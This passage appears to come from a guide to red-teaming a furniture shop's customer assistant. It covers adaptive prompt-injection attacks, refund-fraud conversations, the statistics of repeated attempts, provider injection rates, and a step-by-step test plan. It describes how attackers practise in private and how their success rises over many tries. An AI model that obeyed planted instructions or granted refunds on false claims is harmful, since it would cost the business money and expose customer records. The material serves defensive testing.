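Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, and they gave the attacker's search each filter's confidence score. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because these plan their actions in advance, and attacks on such a plan would fail in most of the study's scenarios.

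Attacking the furniture shop is harder. Someone seeking a refund needs an account and an order, can get only one automatic refund every 90 days, and is referred to an employee after three flags. Someone who submits an enquiry form never sees the summary, and attackers who couldn't see replies did very badly in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

However, attackers can practise in private by renting a model, giving it a prompt like the shop's and refining their messages. When Jain and colleagues replayed message sequences that had already worked once, the sequences worked again 67% of the time on the same model but 12% of the time on a different one. Practice therefore helps most if the attacker knows which model the shop uses.

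A defence that slows attackers down can be enough when each success earns them little. At the shop's assumed rate of one success in 20, a refund seeker earns about £30 an hour. If a better prompt cuts the rate to one in 200, they earn £3 an hour and will probably give up. Nasr and colleagues would still count the prompt as broken, though they think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

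A defense's effect on ordinary tasks matters as well. With Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46 but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, too great a loss for a shop to accept. PromptGuard reduced usefulness by only two percentage points, but raised the median to only 21. Neither would be enough to protect the customer records, because a thief who expects to steal thousands of them would be willing to make 46 tries. The shop therefore has to rely on code that keeps the records away from the model.

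### How many attempts are enough

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is how a 1% chance becomes 63% over 100 attempts, as with the enquiry forms. The same formula shows how little a clean test proves. Suppose the programmers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest rate that could plausibly produce such a result, they can look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

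(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

When testing finds no failures, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives a rough upper bound on the true failure rate. An assistant with no failures in 300 attempts could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

| True chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Clean attempts needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
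| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Small differences between versions can also be due to chance. Suppose 9 of 300 attacks beat the old prompt and 3 of 300 beat the new one. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that all attempts are equally likely to work, but some openings are much easier to exploit than others. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which its model Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

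An older model shows the same effect across repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack broke that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first few attempts find the easy weaknesses, and later ones often run into cases that the model reliably resists.

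An attacker who reads each refusal may improve with every attempt, so a formula based on the first attempt greatly underestimates the chance of eventual success. In the contests of Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in the first round 0.3% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success about 5% of the time, less than half the measured 11.4%.

Repetition also makes a test look larger than it is. If the programmers run ten attack stories 30 times each and none works, they have made 300 attempts but tried only ten ideas. If each story either always works or never does, the result can't rule out that a quarter of all such stories would work. They learn more from 100 stories run three times each. The repeats are still useful because the model's answers vary, so an attack that fails once may work the next time.

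### Choosing who does the attacking

| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, such as AgentDojo | Comparing an application before and after a change | Its attacks are public and don't adapt |
| Automated attacker | Making thousands of attempts on the shop's own application | It finds only what its model can think of and is willing to write |
| Public competition | Collecting ideas from hundreds of people | It needs prizes and a copy that strangers can attack |
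| Hired testers | Finding weaknesses specific to one business | They make few attempts, and their skill varies |
| Model provider's published figures | Making a shortlist of models | The provider tested other tools and other attackers |

Fixed benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting one of them because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum. An old benchmark can still show that an update has broken something, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a model will resist a new attack.

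The shop should use more than one attacking model in an automated test. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone, although they made three times as many attempts.

A furniture shop has little reason to run its own competition, but it can benefit from competitions that others run. The security company Gray Swan worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers to turn competition entries into a benchmark of 28 scenarios, which Anthropic now uses. To test its own assistant, the shop would do better to hire a tester. Someone who knows retail fraud may notice within an hour that the assistant never asks for a photo.

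The programmers should also spend a day attacking their own work. Nasr and colleagues recommend this because whoever built a defence is often best placed to see its weaknesses.

### Why a provider's figures don't carry over

Providers publish test results in a document called a *system card*. The July card for Claude Opus 5 covers planted instructions in three settings. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards, with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

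| Model | Writing code | Operating a screen | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Each column used different attackers, so the columns are not directly comparable, but the ranking of the models changes between them. Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 when operating a screen but did about 30 times worse when browsing. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When it operated a screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

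OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The security company NeuralTrust quotes a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol with connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services, and 0.910 with function calls, such as the shop's order lookup and refund tool.

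The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues organised a competition in which teams wrote their own defensive software around the same model. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defences. The safer systems were not noticeably less helpful on ordinary requests, although the two measurements may have used different versions of the teams' software. In Anthropic's browsing test, extra safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 5 to zero across 129 scenarios. Those safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products, so a shop that only rents the model has to find out which of them it gets.

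Most importantly for the furniture shop, Anthropic's figures cover instructions hidden in material that an agent reads for a trusted user, whereas the shop's main remaining attacker is the user. A model that ignores every hidden instruction could still accept a customer's false claim about a refund.

Providers also differ in which injection tests they publish. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported tests in four settings, OpenAI reported tests in one setting for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

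The figures are still useful for choosing which models to test. On the 28-scenario benchmark, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with a rival's, but a tenfold difference is hard to ignore. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on this benchmark.

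### A test plan for the shop assistant

The programmers should run the tests in a separate project with its own key and spending limit. Otherwise the tests could use up the live assistant's daily budget and leave customers without it.

1. **Test the code without the model.** The programmers call the refund function directly with another customer's order, an order that has already had a refund, an amount above £50 and two identical requests at the same moment. They also request a thirteenth refund in one day. The function must refuse everything it should, every time, and pay only one of the two identical requests.
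2. **Look for leaks.** They submit forms and reviews with harmless planted instructions, and search all answers and outgoing requests for the invented customer's email address. A single appearance fails the test, because the redesigned applications should have no way to send it.
3. **Run the ordinary conversations.** At least 285 of the 300 must end correctly, or 95%. Chance alone can move this result by about 2.5 points, so a drop of one point between versions is no reason for alarm.
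4. **Attack the refund policy.** Two attacking models work through 100 fraud stories, three times each. In each of the 300 runs, the attacker can start up to 15 conversations and read every reply. The assistant passes if no more than 8 runs end in an excluded refund.
5. **Hire a person.** Once a year, a tester who has read the system prompt and the refund code spends two days on the assistant. Every success becomes a new story for step 4.

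The limit of eight failures comes from the shop's assumption, in its ranking of threats, that one refund attempt in twenty succeeds. The shop can accept that loss, so the test should reject an assistant that fails 5% of the time or more. An assistant with a true failure rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. These figures treat the 300 runs as independent, which is only roughly true, so the weakness behind any story that works all three times needs fixing even if the assistant passes.

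The test is deliberately harsh, because few real customers would try 15 times. But it leaves out customers who lie about damage, so the daily limit and the employee who reads the refund list have to deal with them.

Step 4 is cheap. At 6.3 cents per conversation, the assistant's side costs at most:

300 × 15 × $0.063 = $283.50

The attacking models might cost about the same again. Writing the 100 stories and reading the successful conversations will take much longer than running the test.

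A pass applies only to the version that the programmers tested. These events call for a new test:

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same one | Everything, with the old precautions both on and off |
| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Step 1 for that tool, then step 4 with stories that aim to misuse it |
| New content source, such as courier updates or customers' photos | Step 2 with text planted in that source, aimed at every tool the model can use |
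| Changed system prompt or filter | Steps 3 and 4 |
| New kind of attack, in the news or the shop's own logs | Step 4 with new stories based on it |

The provider may also change something without the shop noticing. Jain and colleagues warn that the behaviour and default settings of models accessed through a provider's service can change over time. The programmers can request a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and run 50 old attacks against it every week. If the attacks' success rate jumped to 10%, the weekly run would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. The run would miss a rise to 1% in about three weeks out of five.
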